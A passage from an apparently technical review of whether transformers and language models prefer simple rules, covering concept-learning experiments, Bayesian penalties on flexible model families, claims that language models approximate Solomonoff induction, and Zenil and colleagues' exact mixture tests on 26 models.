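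Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* that, for this version and for another that forbids nested counts, the number of training strings needed is at most exponential in the size of the shortest formula. The previous bound was doubly exponential.

This helps explain a case that seemed to contradict the theory. Suppose a string counts as correct if it has an even number of a's and at most 2k of them. C-RASP can express this for any fixed k, yet transformers generalise poorly once k is fairly large. The formula has to list every allowed count (0, 2, 4, ..., 2k), and Zetzsche and colleagues prove that its size must grow in proportion to k. A formula for "more than k a's" only has to contain the number k, so its size grows with the number of digits in k. The bound on training strings is exponential in k for the parity task but only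 polynomial for the counting task.

They trained the same four-layer transformer on both tasks and tested it on strings up to three times the training length. On the counting task, accuracy on the longest strings never fell below 93.8% for any k up to 64. On the parity task, it was nearly perfect for k = 2, then fell to 93.1% for k = 4, 84.2% for k = 8 and 74.2% for k = 64. A network that checked only the upper limit and ignored parity would have scored higher than that last figure, at least 75%, because half of the test strings were correct and a quarter had too many a's.

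This is probably the clearest sign that the length of a description, and not just its existence, predicts how hard a task is for a transformer. But sensitivity could also explain the result, because as k grows, there are more strings on which changing one letter changes the answer. A fairer test would replace the even numbers with a long, irregular list of wide ranges, such as 0 to 9, 23 to 41 and 60 to 75. The formula would still be long, but changing one letter would rarely change the answer.

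## Do models infer the simpler rule from examples in a prompt?

A trained language model can often learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt, without changing its weights. This ability, called in-context learning, lets researchers test which rules a model infers without training a new network for each rule. They took the basic method from psychology, where experimenters had long used examples to teach people invented categories.

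### Learning categories from examples

Feldman (2000), in *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning*, showed people drawings of amoebas whose nuclei varied in shape, size, shading and number. The amoebas appeared on a screen, sorted into members and non-members of an invented species, and people then had to classify each one from memory. Feldman measured a species' complexity by the length of the shortest Boolean formula for it, so "a and b, or a and not b" was only as complex as "a".

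Feldman tested people on 41 types of rule with three or four features, and their accuracy fell as the formulas for the rules got longer. They also did better when fewer than half of the examples fit the rule, whatever the length of its formula. Formula length and whether the examples that fit were the minority together explained about half of the variation in accuracy.

An older experiment compared six types of rule with three features and four members. Feldman gave their complexities as 1, 4, 6, 6, 6 and 10, which matched their order of difficulty for people. The hardest was parity, which transformers also learn badly. But Feldman shortened the formulas by heuristic methods such as factoring, and at least two of them can be shortened further. If a′ stands for "not a" and ab for "a and b", one of the rules listed at 6 is "a′b′c′ or a′b′c or a′bc′ or ab′c". It reduces to "a′c′ or b′c", which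 has a length of 4. That gives it the same complexity as a rule that people found easier, so complexity matches human difficulty less exactly than it first appeared. An exhaustive search of all short formulas would have avoided the error.

### The meaning of "bnik"

Wang, McCoy and Steinert-Threlkeld (2024), in *Minimization of Boolean Complexity in In-Context Concept Learning*, adapted this kind of experiment to language models. Their prompts teach an invented word, "bnik", through short questions and answers. When bnik means "less than half", a prompt might state that there are 17 plants and that Alice has 13 of them, ask whether Alice has "bnik of the plants", and answer no. After 20 examples, ten answered yes and ten answered no, the model has to answer a new question.

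The rules come from a small language of comparisons, fractions, "and", and "or". A rule's complexity is the number of operators in its shortest expression, and multiplying the total by a fraction counts as one operator.

| Operators | Parts of the rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One comparison with a number | Fewer than 5 |
| 2 | One comparison with a fraction of the total | Less than half |
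| 3 | Two comparisons with numbers | More than 5 and fewer than 10 |
| 4 | One comparison of each kind | More than 12 and less than half |
| 5 | Two comparisons with fractions, or three with numbers | More than a quarter and less than two thirds |

Wang and colleagues dropped any rule that was almost the same as a simpler one. For example, "more than 5 but not 7" differs from "more than 5" only for the number 7, so a model could get nearly every answer right without learning the exception. They then picked 18 rules at random for each level of complexity and tested each rule with 1,000 prompts. Half of the correct answers were yes, so guessing would be 50% accurate.

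Average accuracy fell from 83% on the simplest rules to 66% on the most complex for Gemma 2 9B, and from 90% to 74% for Qwen2 72B. Across the four models tested, the correlation between complexity and accuracy ranged from −0.85 to −0.96. These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because each is calculated from only five points, the average accuracies at the five complexity levels. Averaging hides the differences between rules at the same level, so complexity probably predicts the difficulty of a single rule much less well.

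Another weakness of the measure is that numbers and fractions add nothing to a rule's complexity. Suppose each of the seven operators takes log₂ 7, or 2.8 bits, a number from 0 to 100 takes 6.7 bits, and one of the nine fractions takes 3.2 bits. "Fewer than 37" then takes 9.5 bits and "less than half" takes 8.8, which reverses their order of complexity. Rules with the same count can also differ in difficulty. *Complexity of In-Context Concept Learning in Language Models* (Wang, 2025), a thesis that extends this work, found that one model learned "more than" rules better than equally complex "less than" rules.

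Experiments with other rules show a similar fall. In *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025) gave language models text versions of a task in which people had learned 112 rules about coloured shapes. Of these rules, 34 depend only on the object being classified, such as "blue or small", and 78 also depend on the rest of the set, such as "the only blue object". In the last quarter of each run, GPT-4 classified 98.7% of objects correctly under the first kind of rule and 73.7% under the second. People scored 93.2% and 79.2%.

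### Accuracy and preference

A preference for simple rules would lower accuracy on complex ones, but accuracy could also fall for other reasons. Suppose the total is always 100, and the 20 examples are evenly spaced between 0 and 100. A rule with one cut-off leaves about 5% of the range undecided, between the last yes and the first no, and a rule with two cut-offs leaves about 10%. A learner that already knew each rule's form, and so had no need to prefer one form to another, would still make more mistakes on the second rule.

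Rules with fractions also require more arithmetic, and some of the simpler rules have everyday names. "Less than half", for example, is a more common phrase than "more than 12 and less than half". The bnik experiments therefore show that models are worse at inferring or applying complex rules, but not that a model picks the simpler rule when it has a choice.

*Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) gave GPT-3 prompts in which two features of the example texts predicted the labels equally well, then tested it on texts where the two features predicted different labels. When one feature was sentiment and the other was something superficial like punctuation, GPT-3 strongly favoured sentiment. In this case it favoured the rule that matters more in ordinary language, even though a program that recognises sentiment is far longer than the one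 line needed to check for a punctuation mark.

Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025) used the same design in *In-Context Occam's Razor*, but with rules that have no such everyday meaning. They gave GPT-4 strings of five to seven bits, each with a label of 0 or 1. The simple rule copies the first bit (complexity 1 in Feldman's measure), and the complex rule takes the majority of three other bits (complexity 5). Every example fitted both rules, but the rules gave different labels for the final string. Over 50 prompts for each number of examples, GPT-4's answers mostly matched the first bit.

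This is better evidence of a preference than a fall in accuracy is, but a learner with no preference for short rules could give much the same answers. In the ambiguous examples, the first bit always matches the label, while each of the other three bits matches it 75% of the time. A hypothetical learner could predict the label by a weighted vote of all four bits, weighting each in proportion to how far its match rate exceeds 50%. The first bit would get twice the weight of each of the others, so it would decide the answer unless all three disagreed with it. On the test questions, this learner would follow the first bit 75% of the time.

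GPT-4's answers would also mean little if it could never infer the majority rule. To check this, Deora and colleagues used prompts whose labels followed the majority, and GPT-4's answers agreed more with the majority rule. However, by their description, the two rules disagree on these examples and on the final question. There are only two labels, so the correct label was always the opposite of the first bit, and GPT-4 could have answered correctly by flipping that bit without computing a majority. A fairer check would mix examples on which the rules agree with examples on which they disagree.

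### Small transformers with a known training mix

Deora and colleagues also trained small transformers from scratch, so they knew which rules the networks had seen. One experiment used Markov chains, which are random sequences where the probabilities for the next symbol depend only on the last few symbols. In an order-1 chain they depend on the last symbol alone, and in an order-3 chain on the last three. Any order-1 chain is also an order-3 chain in which the two older symbols make no difference, so its sequences fit both descriptions.

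Half of the transformer's training sequences came from random Markov chains of order 1 and half from random chains of order 3. When prompted with a sequence from a new order-1 chain, the transformer predicted the next symbol from how often each symbol had followed the current one in the prompt. When the new chain had order 3, it used the last three symbols. It could have used three symbols every time, but those counts are noisier because each combination of three occurs less often than a single symbol.

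In another experiment, the transformer had to predict a weighted sum of 10 or 20 inputs without being given the weights. In half of the training tasks, only the first half of the inputs mattered. With 20 inputs and 15 examples, many sets of weights fit perfectly, but only one used just the first ten inputs. The transformer's predictions were close to those of this simpler solution. Given the training tasks, the simpler solution was the right one, because data that depended on all 20 inputs would almost never fit a ten-input rule by accident.

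Whether the transformer showed this preference depended on its training. After training only on chains of order 3, it kept using three symbols even for sequences of order 1. In a test with different training mixes, it learned to use one symbol for chains of order 1 even when they made up only a tenth of the data. Architecture also mattered, as LSTMs needed a much larger network to choose the right order reliably. These results suggest that a transformer learns from its training data that some tasks are simple, and then recognises such tasks in a prompt.

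### Why flexible families pay a penalty

Deora and colleagues explain the choice of the lower order with Bayes' theorem. If two families of rules are equally likely at the start, the odds between them after seeing the data x are

P(x | simple family) / P(x | flexible family).

When a family has free parameters, its probability for x is an average over all possible values of those parameters. A family's probabilities for all possible data sets of the same size add up to 1. A flexible family can fit many data sets, so it assigns less probability to each.

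A coin gives a small case that can be worked out exactly. The simple family contains only the fair coin, which gives any particular sequence of 100 flips a probability of 2^(−100). The flexible family contains coins with every possible probability of heads, from 0 to 1, all equally likely. Under this family, all 101 possible numbers of heads are equally likely, and so are all sequences with the same number. A particular sequence with h heads therefore has probability

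1 / (101 × C(100, h)),

where C(100, h) is the number of ways to place h heads among 100 flips. For 50 heads, the odds are 8 to 1 in favour of the fair coin. The flexible family contains the fair coin too, so its best member fits the data equally well. It loses because most of its members fit badly and bring down the average. With 60 heads the two families are almost even, and with 70 the odds are 427 to 1 in favour of the flexible family.

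The size of the penalty follows from how precisely data can determine a parameter. After n flips, one can estimate the probability of heads to within roughly 1/√n. Only about that fraction of the possible values fits the data well, and the rest add almost nothing to the average. The average is therefore roughly the best fit multiplied by 1/√n. Taking the logarithm turns this factor into a loss of ½ log₂ n bits. For p parameters, the fractions multiply and the losses add up:

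log₂ P(x | family) ≈ log₂ P(x | best values) − (p/2) log₂ n.

For 100 flips and one parameter, the formula gives a penalty of 3.3 bits. The exact value for 50 heads is 3.0.

A Markov chain with two symbols has two free parameters if its order is 1 and eight if its order is 3, one for each combination of preceding symbols. For a sequence of 300 symbols, the six extra parameters add a penalty of about 25 bits. This is an overestimate, because each combination of three symbols occurs only about 37 times, so its parameter is estimated less precisely than it would be from all 300. If the chain's true order is 3, the advantage of the better fit grows in proportion to n while the penalty grows only with log n, so the more flexible family scores better once the sequence is long enough.

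### From family size to description length

This penalty makes a learner favour simpler families, but it depends on how much freedom a family has and does not involve programs. *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (Dalal, Misra and Parekh, 2026) studies a case where the link with description length is easy to see. A function maps the numbers 0 to 15 to the same 16 numbers, with no two inputs sharing an output. Half the time it is a rotation, which adds a fixed amount and starts again from 0 after 15. Otherwise it is drawn from all of the roughly 21 trillion one-to-one functions.

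The first example can't favour either family, because any single pair fits some rotation. If it maps 3 to 5, a rotation must map 4 to 6, while an arbitrary one-to-one function could map 4 to any of the 15 remaining numbers. If the second example does map 4 to 6, the odds are 15 to 1 in favour of a rotation. A third matching example multiplies the odds by 14, giving 210 to 1, or a probability of 99.5%.

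The starting probabilities amount to a code for functions. One bit identifies the family. A rotation then takes 4 more bits, because there are 16 of them, while an arbitrary one-to-one function takes about 44. A learner that knows these probabilities therefore acts as though it had a program-length prior in a language where rotations take 5 bits and other functions take about 45. The experimenter set these lengths by choosing what to train on. If the structured family had contained 16 arbitrary functions instead of the rotations, each would also have had a 5-bit description, and the same calculation would have favoured them.

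A transformer with 2.8 million parameters learned to make this inference well. The probability it gave to the rotation family differed from the exact prediction by 0.04 on average, and larger transformers came even closer. But it never learned to recognise functions of the form ax + b modulo 17, although there are only 272 of these and each takes about 9 bits in the same kind of code. A transformer nine times as large did no better. When each prompt gave the numbers new random names, the transformers failed on rotations too, even though the prompt explained the names. A short description in the training mix therefore doesn't guarantee that a transformer will find the rule, because it also has to learn the calculation that detects the rule. Better training might still overcome the failure on ax + b, since starting with easier data helped some networks learn rotations and wasn't tried for ax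 + b.

### A trade-off during training

A network can also solve the same prompts with different strategies, and the strategy it uses may change during training. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, trained transformers on draws from a fixed set of urns that held several kinds of ball in different proportions. A memorising strategy stores the proportions in every training urn and infers which urn the current draws came from. A generalising strategy estimates the proportions from the draws in the prompt, so it also works on new urns.

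Memorising gives a lower loss on the training urns, but it takes a longer description, which has to include every urn. Wurgaft and colleagues combine the two considerations in a formula for the log odds of memorising over generalising:

η = γN^(1−α)ΔL − (K_M^β − K_G^β) ln 2.

Here N is the number of training steps, ΔL is how much lower the memorising strategy's loss is, and K_M and K_G are the complexities of the two strategies. The constants α, β and γ come from fitting the formula to the behaviour of trained networks. Early in training N is small, so the complexity term outweighs the advantage in loss and the network generalises. Later that advantage builds up, and the network may switch to memorising. With more urns, the memorising strategy becomes more complex and its advantage in loss shrinks, so the switch takes longer.

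With only these three fitted constants, the formula closely predicted the transformers' outputs. The rank correlation was 0.97 on the urn task, and the fit was similarly good on a regression task and a classification task. Larger networks switched to memorising more readily, which the formula represents with a smaller β, meaning a weaker penalty on complexity.

The good fit supports a trade-off, but it's weaker evidence for a simplicity bias that acts as a program-length prior. Wurgaft and colleagues build the bias into the formula. They estimate K by compressing the code and data for each strategy, and the fitted exponent β means the penalty need not be proportional to length. Part of the delay may arise simply because a network trained on more urns sees each one less often and so takes longer to memorise it. The model also covers only two strategies, and Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge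 that their assumed link between a strategy's compressed size and how hard it is for a transformer to implement is probably too simple.

### Tests on newer models

Dalal and colleagues ran the most recent of these tests on large models, using functions that undo themselves. If such a function sends 3 to 9, it must send 9 to 3. The prompt told a model that a function on the numbers 0 to 15 was one-to-one, listed some input-output pairs, and asked for the function's output on a number already listed as an output. The researchers calculated from the answers how much probability the model gave to the family of self-undoing functions, and compared this with the exact value.

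| Model | Average error in the family's probability |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.18 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.29 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.36 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.42 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.50 |
| Small transformer trained on the task | 0.004 |

The probabilities from all five large models moved in the right direction as the evidence grew, but they were far from the exact ones. Some of the error comes from the method, because the researchers had to estimate probabilities for Claude and Gemini from 20 sampled answers per question, and could see only the five most likely tokens for the OpenAI models.

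A bigger problem is that the exact values assume that half of the functions undo themselves, which the prompt didn't mention. Only about one in ten million one-to-one functions on 16 numbers belongs to this family. A model that took the prompt literally and treated every one-to-one function as equally likely would need far more than a few matching pairs to conclude that a function undoes itself. It would get a large error on the test even though its reasoning was sound. The results therefore can't distinguish poor inference from a different starting assumption. Telling the models how the functions were chosen would remove most of this ambiguity.

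Asking for explicit reasoning didn't help. When Dalal and colleagues told three of the models to think step by step, 6% to 9% of the final answers were correct, close to the 6.25% expected from guessing among 16 numbers. GPT-4o was right 21.4% of the time when they instead read its answer directly from its next-token probabilities. Its written reasoning correctly stated that the output had to be an unused number, but missed the self-undoing pattern and ended in a guess. This comparison used a single prompt format and a small sample. The result is consistent with a broader test in *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* (Sun and Saparov, 2025), which found that models had trouble producing hypotheses that were both correct and as simple as possible.

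## Do model predictions behave like an average over short programs?

Solomonoff induction averages over all the programs that fit the data, so a model can choose the simpler of two rules without matching it. Several researchers argue that language models approximate this average. Zenil and colleagues disagree, and they tested 26 models against a class of programs small enough that they could calculate the exact average.

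### The case for an approximation

In *Transformers As Approximations of Solomonoff Induction*, Young and Witbrock (2024) propose that transformers are limited versions of Solomonoff induction and come closer to it than other predictors do. One reason they give is that a transformer with the right weights can simulate any Turing machine, so it could in principle represent any program. They also appeal to the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a large random network already contains small subnetworks that would do well on a task if trained alone. Training might then resemble Solomonoff induction by giving more influence to the subnetworks that fit the data.

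These are weak reasons, because a network that can represent every program need not weight programs by length. Simulating every Turing machine also takes unlimited memory or numerical precision, which real networks lack. Young and Witbrock present the idea as a hypothesis and list evidence against it, including that transformers generalise worse on tasks that require more powerful machines. They therefore suggest that a transformer may instead average over simpler machines with a fixed amount of memory.

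Wan and Mei (2025) make a stronger claim in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, and offer a proof. They use the model to compress a text x by arithmetic coding, which takes about as many bits as its log-loss. They then build programs from this code, the number of steps needed to decode it, and a random seed s for generating a continuation. The total weight of these programs is

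M̄(x) = Σ 2^(−length of the program for x and s),

with one term for each seed. Solomonoff induction counts all of these programs and many others, so M̄(x) can't exceed the full Solomonoff weight M(x). A lower log-loss means a shorter code, which raises M̄(x) towards M(x). Wan and Mei also show that the next-token predictions from M̄, rescaled to add up to 1, are approximately the model's own.

That last result would hold for any predictor. A predictor that gives every token the same probability also defines a code, and the same derivation recovers its uniform predictions. The link to Solomonoff induction depends on the further assumption that M̄(x) is close to M(x). Zenil and colleagues point out that Wan and Mei state this assumption explicitly in a later version of their work. Lowering the loss doesn't show that the assumption holds, because M̄(x) can rise and still remain far below M(x).

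Another difficulty is that Wan and Mei don't count the model's weights in a program's length, even though the program needs them to decode the text. They build the weights into the universal machine instead. This is allowed in theory because changing the machine changes program lengths by at most a constant, but for a model with 8 billion 16-bit weights, that constant could be as large as 128 billion bits. With the model built into the machine, the texts with short descriptions are those to which the model assigns high probability, so the measure of simplicity is no longer independent of the model.

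Wan and Mei also tested the practical prediction that examples a model finds hard are more useful in a prompt than examples it finds easy. The hard examples gave higher accuracy in all 12 comparisons. The gain was 13 percentage points for a small Qwen model on spam detection, but only 0.1 points for a larger one on labelling emotions. This is weak evidence for Solomonoff induction, since many accounts of learning would predict that hard examples are more informative. The experiment also did not compare either set with randomly chosen examples.

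### What next-token training guarantees

Zenil and colleagues base their main objection on the training objective. If P is the distribution of the training texts and Q is the model's distribution, then

average log-loss = H(P) + D(P‖Q).

The first term, the entropy of P, depends only on the data. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when Q equals P and positive otherwise. The best possible model therefore reproduces P, and the formula contains no term for programs or their lengths. Suppose that half of the training sequences come from a 4-bit program and half from a 20-bit program. The ideal model initially assigns the two programs equal probability, whereas a program-length prior makes the shorter one 65,536 times as probable as the longer one. More computing power would bring a model closer to the same P.

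Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026) draw a more favourable conclusion from the same mathematics in *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*. Training data come from many sources, so P is itself a mixture, weighted by how often each source occurs. A model that matched P would have to average over the sources that could have produced the prompt, weighting each by its posterior probability. If the sources were random programs on a universal machine, this averaging would be Solomonoff induction. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) trained networks on data generated in roughly this way in *Learning Universal Predictors*. Genewein and colleagues suggest that a varied collection of text, code and mathematics might be a rough substitute for random programs.

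The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Zenil and colleagues accept that a network could learn to average over programs, and deny only that the training objective guarantees it. Genewein and colleagues accept that their argument requires a network flexible enough to represent this average and training good enough to find it. Whether real networks trained on ordinary data learn it remains an empirical question.

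The evidence on small problems is mixed. Genewein and colleagues describe networks trained to predict flips of a coin whose bias changes at unknown times. Over 256 flips, the networks' total log-loss differed from the exact Bayesian method's by only about 0.01 nats. But transformers trained on 256-symbol sequences from a different kind of source failed badly on sequences of 1,024 symbols, which the exact method predicted well. Genewein and colleagues also cite a study by Falck and colleagues of data whose order carries no information. For such data, adding a Bayesian predictor's own samples to its input should leave its predictions unchanged on average, but large language models systematically violated this condition.

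In *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention*, Chedid (2026) works out when attention computes a Bayesian average of internal values. Such an average can lose information that the prediction needs. For example, an average of 0 could come from all 0s or from equal numbers of −1s and +1s. The online post *Proof idea* sketches an argument that Bayesian learning over a transformer's weights would be a limited form of Solomonoff induction. Ordinary training instead adjusts a single set of weights step by step, so the argument applies to it only as far as the two procedures give similar results.

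Another post, *llm in context learning as approximating solomonoff*, tested this directly by having GPT-2 models predict 10,000 binary sequences generated by random programs. The GPT-2 models had no special training for the task, but they did clearly better than Markov models trained on other sequences of the same kind. Larger GPT-2 models were not consistently better than smaller ones. The result suggests that GPT-2 uses patterns that Markov models miss, but many predictors could use such patterns without weighting programs by length.

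### A class of 177,591 programs

A sharper test needs a class of programs whose average can be calculated exactly. Zenil and colleagues use 177,591 programs that generate sequences of the symbols 0, 1 and 2. Some repeat one symbol or a short block forever. Others use a table that gives the next symbol for every possible previous symbol (order-one rules) or pair of previous symbols (order-two rules).

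| Family | Programs | Length in bits | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 3 | 3.58 | 30.5% |
| Block of 2 | 9 | 6.17 | 15.2% |
| Block of 3 | 27 | 8.34 | 10.2% |
| Block of 4 | 81 | 10.34 | 7.6% |
| Block of 5 | 243 | 12.25 | 6.1% |
| Order-one rule | 81 | 9.34 | 15.2% |
| Order-two rule | 177,147 | 20.43 | 15.2% |

Specifying one of three symbols takes log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits. Each program also needs a codeword for its family, which takes two bits for constants and blocks and three for rules. A block of L symbols needs another log₂ L bits to state its length. The lengths of a constant, a block of two and an order-two rule are therefore:

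- 1.585 + 2 = 3.58 bits for a constant, which specifies one symbol;
- 2 × 1.585 + 2 + 1 = 6.17 bits for a block of two;
- 11 × 1.585 + 3 = 20.43 bits for an order-two rule, which specifies nine table entries and two starting symbols.

Each program's weight is its program-length prior divided by the sum of the prior over the whole class. That sum is 0.82, which satisfies the Kraft inequality. Each constant has about 118,000 times the weight of an order-two rule. The order-two rules make up 99.7% of the programs but have only 15% of the total weight.

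A mixture weights each sequence by the total weight of the programs that generate it. For instance, the program that repeats the block 012 takes 8.34 bits. One order-one rule and 729 order-two rules also generate 0, 1, 2, 0, 1, 2 and so on, so the sequence's total weight is equivalent to 7.6 bits. Over the first 40 symbols, the 177,591 programs produce 3,945 different sequences.

### How far a mixture can fall behind

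The test uses a mathematical property called dominance. Suppose a mixture M gives weight w to one of its components, C. The other components can only add to the mixture's probability for a sequence x, so

M(x) ≥ w × C(x).

Taking logarithms and reversing the signs gives

log-loss of M ≤ log-loss of C + log₂(1/w).

If a mixture gives a component C weight w = 0.5, the mixture's total log loss on any sequence, however long, is at most one bit higher than C's. With w = 0.10, the limit is log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits. Sterkenburg gives the same proof for mixtures with infinitely many components. If a predictor's total log loss exceeds C's by more than the limit on even one sequence, the predictor isn't a mixture with that weight on C.

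For the component C, Zenil and colleagues chose the Krichevsky–Trofimov code, a standard predictor for data in which each symbol is drawn independently. It counts how often each symbol has appeared and adds one half to each count. With three symbols, the probability that the next one is a is

(number of a's so far + 1/2) / (number of symbols so far + 3/2).

After 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, the counts of 0, 1 and 2 are 3, 2 and 0, so the code gives the next symbol a 54% chance of being 0, 38% of being 1 and 8% of being 2. The code doesn't use the order of the symbols, so it misses the alternation and gives 010101 and 000111 the same probability. This is why Zenil and colleagues call it complexity-blind.

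The code does well when one symbol dominates. Its total log-loss is 5.6 bits on 24 identical symbols and 42.7 bits on any sequence with eight of each symbol. A predictor that always gives each symbol a probability of one third has a loss of 38.0 bits in both cases.

Zenil and colleagues combined the class of programs with the code, giving the code a weight of 0.10. This reference mixture fell behind the code by at most 3.316 bits, almost exactly the theoretical limit. A neural network trained on sequences from the class fell 112.4 bits behind and was still losing 5.1 bits per symbol. This gap is weaker evidence against the network than it appears, because the class contains no random sequences, and ideal training on it would produce a network that gives them zero probability. If no program in the class generates the network's worst sequences, we should expect large losses on them.

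### Results for 26 models

Zenil and colleagues take their language-model measurements from their own companion study, which does not seem to be available separately. It covers 26 checkpoints, or saved versions of models, from five families, with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters. Some have extra training for following instructions or reasoning. The researchers gave each model a start-of-document marker followed by a row of digits without spaces, then read its probabilities for 0, 1 and 2 as the next token and rescaled them to add up to 1.

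All 26 models exceeded the 3.32-bit limit on their worst sequence of 24 symbols. The limit depends on the chosen weight of 0.10, though, and a smaller weight allows a larger gap:

| Predictor | Bits behind the code | Largest weight that allows this gap |
|---|---|---|
| Limit for the reference mixture | 3.32 | 1 in 10 |
| Best model | 4.5 | 1 in 23 |
| Median model | 36.5 | 1 in 97 billion |
| Worst model | 128 | 1 in 3 × 10^38 |

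The theory of Solomonoff induction doesn't single out 0.10. Solomonoff induction would give the code a weight of roughly 2^(−L), where L is the length of the shortest program for it. If L were 100 bits, Solomonoff induction itself could fall up to 100 bits behind the code, and the median model's gap would be well within that limit.

The gap on the worst sequence is also a poor measure of a model's general skill. A predictor that learns nothing and always gives each digit a probability of one third does worst on a row of identical digits. After 24 of them it is 32.4 bits behind the code, a smaller gap than at least half of the models have. Models can do worse because they are sometimes confident and wrong. If a model gives the next digit a probability of 0.001 and the code gives it one third, the model loses 8.4 bits to the code in that step. A very strong preference for simple patterns could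 cause this whenever a pattern breaks.

The gaps varied much more between model families than between versions of one model. Three versions of the 14-billion-parameter Ministral 3 were 5 to 7 bits behind, while Gemma 4 models of different sizes were 39 to 125 bits behind. The gap for one Qwen model stayed between 35 and 39 bits when its weights were stored at 1.9 to 8.5 bits each.

### Longer sequences

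A test with 24 symbols can't show whether a model's gap stays within a fixed limit as sequences get longer, because any predictor that never assigns zero probability has a finite gap at that length. Checking whether the gap stops growing is more informative. The uniform predictor's gap, for example, grows from 32 bits after 24 identical digits to 397 bits after 256.

Zenil and colleagues report results up to 256 symbols for six models. The gap settled for the three models closest to the limit. From 96 to 256 symbols, it stayed between 6.7 and 8.3 bits for a Qwen3.5 model with 27 billion parameters, between 7.2 and 7.7 bits for a Qwen3 model with 30 billion, and between 12.0 and 13.1 bits for the basic version of Ministral 3. A mixture that gave the code a weight between about 1/128 and 1/8,192 would show similar gaps.

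The gaps for the other three models kept growing, by a factor of about 1.2 to 1.5 each time the length doubled. This is stronger evidence against a mixture than the results at 24 symbols, because if a mixture includes the code, the gap between them can't grow without limit. It isn't conclusive, since a mixture that gives the code very little weight could have a gap that grows for 256 symbols before reaching its limit.

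### Testing for any mixture over the class

Zenil and colleagues also tested whether the models' predictions could be a mixture of the 177,591 programs with any weights. They looked for the weights that came closest to each model's predictions, then compared the remaining error with the random variation between repeated readings of the same model. They rejected the hypothesis in 80 of 91 cases, each pairing a model with a random set of test sequences. In the other 11, the random variation was too large for a clear answer. When they removed this variation by sending requests to the models one at a time, they rejected the hypothesis for every model.

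Almost any sensible predictor would fail this test. If a sequence begins with five 0s, every program in the class that fits it outputs another 0 next, so a mixture of these programs must give 1 and 2 zero probability. A language model always gives them some probability. Solomonoff induction would also fail, because it includes longer programs outside the class, some of which switch to a different symbol. The rejections therefore show that the models don't restrict themselves to this class, but provide very little evidence about whether they average over a larger one.

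### Other tokens and spaces

Rescaling the probabilities of the three digits discards the probability a model gives to other tokens, which for one model was as much as 83%. Suppose a model gives probabilities of 0.10, 0.05 and 0.02 to the digits 0, 1 and 2. After rescaling, these become 0.59, 0.29 and 0.12, which reduces the loss by 2.6 bits whichever digit comes next. The test therefore measures only how the model divides its probability among the digits. The three models whose gaps settled were also the ones that gave the most probability to other tokens, so rescaling may partly explain why they did well.

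The format of the digits also matters, as it did when Llama 3 simulated coin flips. Zenil and colleagues measured how steeply a model's loss rose with the length of the program that generated a sequence, on a scale where the exact mixture over the class scored 0 and the Krichevsky–Trofimov code scored 1. In the Qwen3.5 family, the score fell from 1.42 for the smallest model to 0.08 for the largest, which looks like a move towards a program-length prior. But in the Gemma 4 family, it rose from 0.70 to 1.63.

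Putting a space after each digit removed much of the Qwen trend. Scores no longer fell steadily across the models with up to 9 billion parameters (0.76, 0.92 and 0.71), and only the improvement in the 27-billion-parameter model remained. The score of a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model changed from 2.47 to −1.74. A measure this sensitive to spacing can't support a conclusion about scale in either direction, and Zenil and colleagues don't draw one.

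The base, instruction-trained and reasoning versions of Ministral 3 scored 0.06, 0.07 and 0.11. The same three versions of a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters scored 0.14, 0.20 and 0.20. Extra training seems to have changed little, but these models already scored near 0, and the comparison used only the format without spaces.

### Which claims the test affects

The measurements show that the tested models do not predict bare digits as a mixture with at least a tenth of its weight on the Krichevsky–Trofimov code, and that they do not average over these 177,591 programs alone. This does not affect Wan and Mei's construction, because it works with any predictor. The models could still be averaging over a larger class, such as Young and Witbrock's machines with finite memory, since a machine with enough memory can produce any finite sequence.

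The models also received no information about the kind of sequences in the test. A row of digits at the start of an ordinary document might be a date, a phone number or part of a table, so a model trained on text can reasonably assign probability to all of these. The reference mixture, however, had the right class of programs and the code built in. A fairer test would first give each model many complete sequences from the class, along with some random ones, and then check whether its gap on new sequences stayed within a fixed limit, both with and without spaces.

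## How close do models come to exact inference over all short programs?

The 177,591 programs that Zenil and colleagues used for their exact average only repeat a block or look up the next symbol in a table. They take no input, so they can't represent a rule that turns one string into another. F-ICL, a benchmark that Ozelim and Zenil released in August 2026, uses a richer class that contains every program of up to 13 instructions for a small machine called F, which could run any computation given unlimited time and memory.

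### Machine F

Machine F has a tape of bits and a head that reads one bit at a time. The input starts at the head's position and runs to the right, and every other cell holds a 0. There are five instructions:

| Instruction | Effect |
|---|---|
| `<` | Move one cell left |
| `>` | Move one cell right |
| `+` | Flip the current bit |
| `[` | If the current bit is 0, jump past the matching `]` |
| `]` | If the current bit is 1, jump back to just after the matching `[` |

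When the program `>+<` runs on the input 10, the head starts on the 1, moves right to the 0, flips it to 1, and moves back. The program then stops and outputs the contents of all the cells the head visited, which is 11. For the input 0, the same program outputs 01.

The brackets form a loop that runs while the current bit is 1, so some programs never stop. For example, `+[]` flips the first input bit and then enters the loop if the result is 1. An input that begins with 0 therefore makes it loop forever, while an input that begins with 1 makes it skip the loop and output 0.

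There are about 1.5 billion strings of 1 to 13 instructions, of which 86 million are valid programs, in which every bracket has a partner. Ozelim and Zenil ran the valid programs on all 511 inputs of up to eight bits, with limits of 1,024 steps and 128 cells. The code has six symbols, the five instructions and an end marker, so a program of L instructions has a length of (L + 1) × log₂ 6 bits, rounded up. This gives 6 bits for one instruction and 37 bits for 13. Under the program-length prior, the three valid programs with one instruction have 32% of the total weight, while those with 13 instructions have only about 0.3%, although they make up 78% of the valid programs.

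### The exact posterior

Suppose a hidden program has produced some known outputs, and the task is to predict its output for a new input. As in Solomonoff induction, programs that contradict an example drop out, and the rest keep their relative weights. The probability of an output s is then

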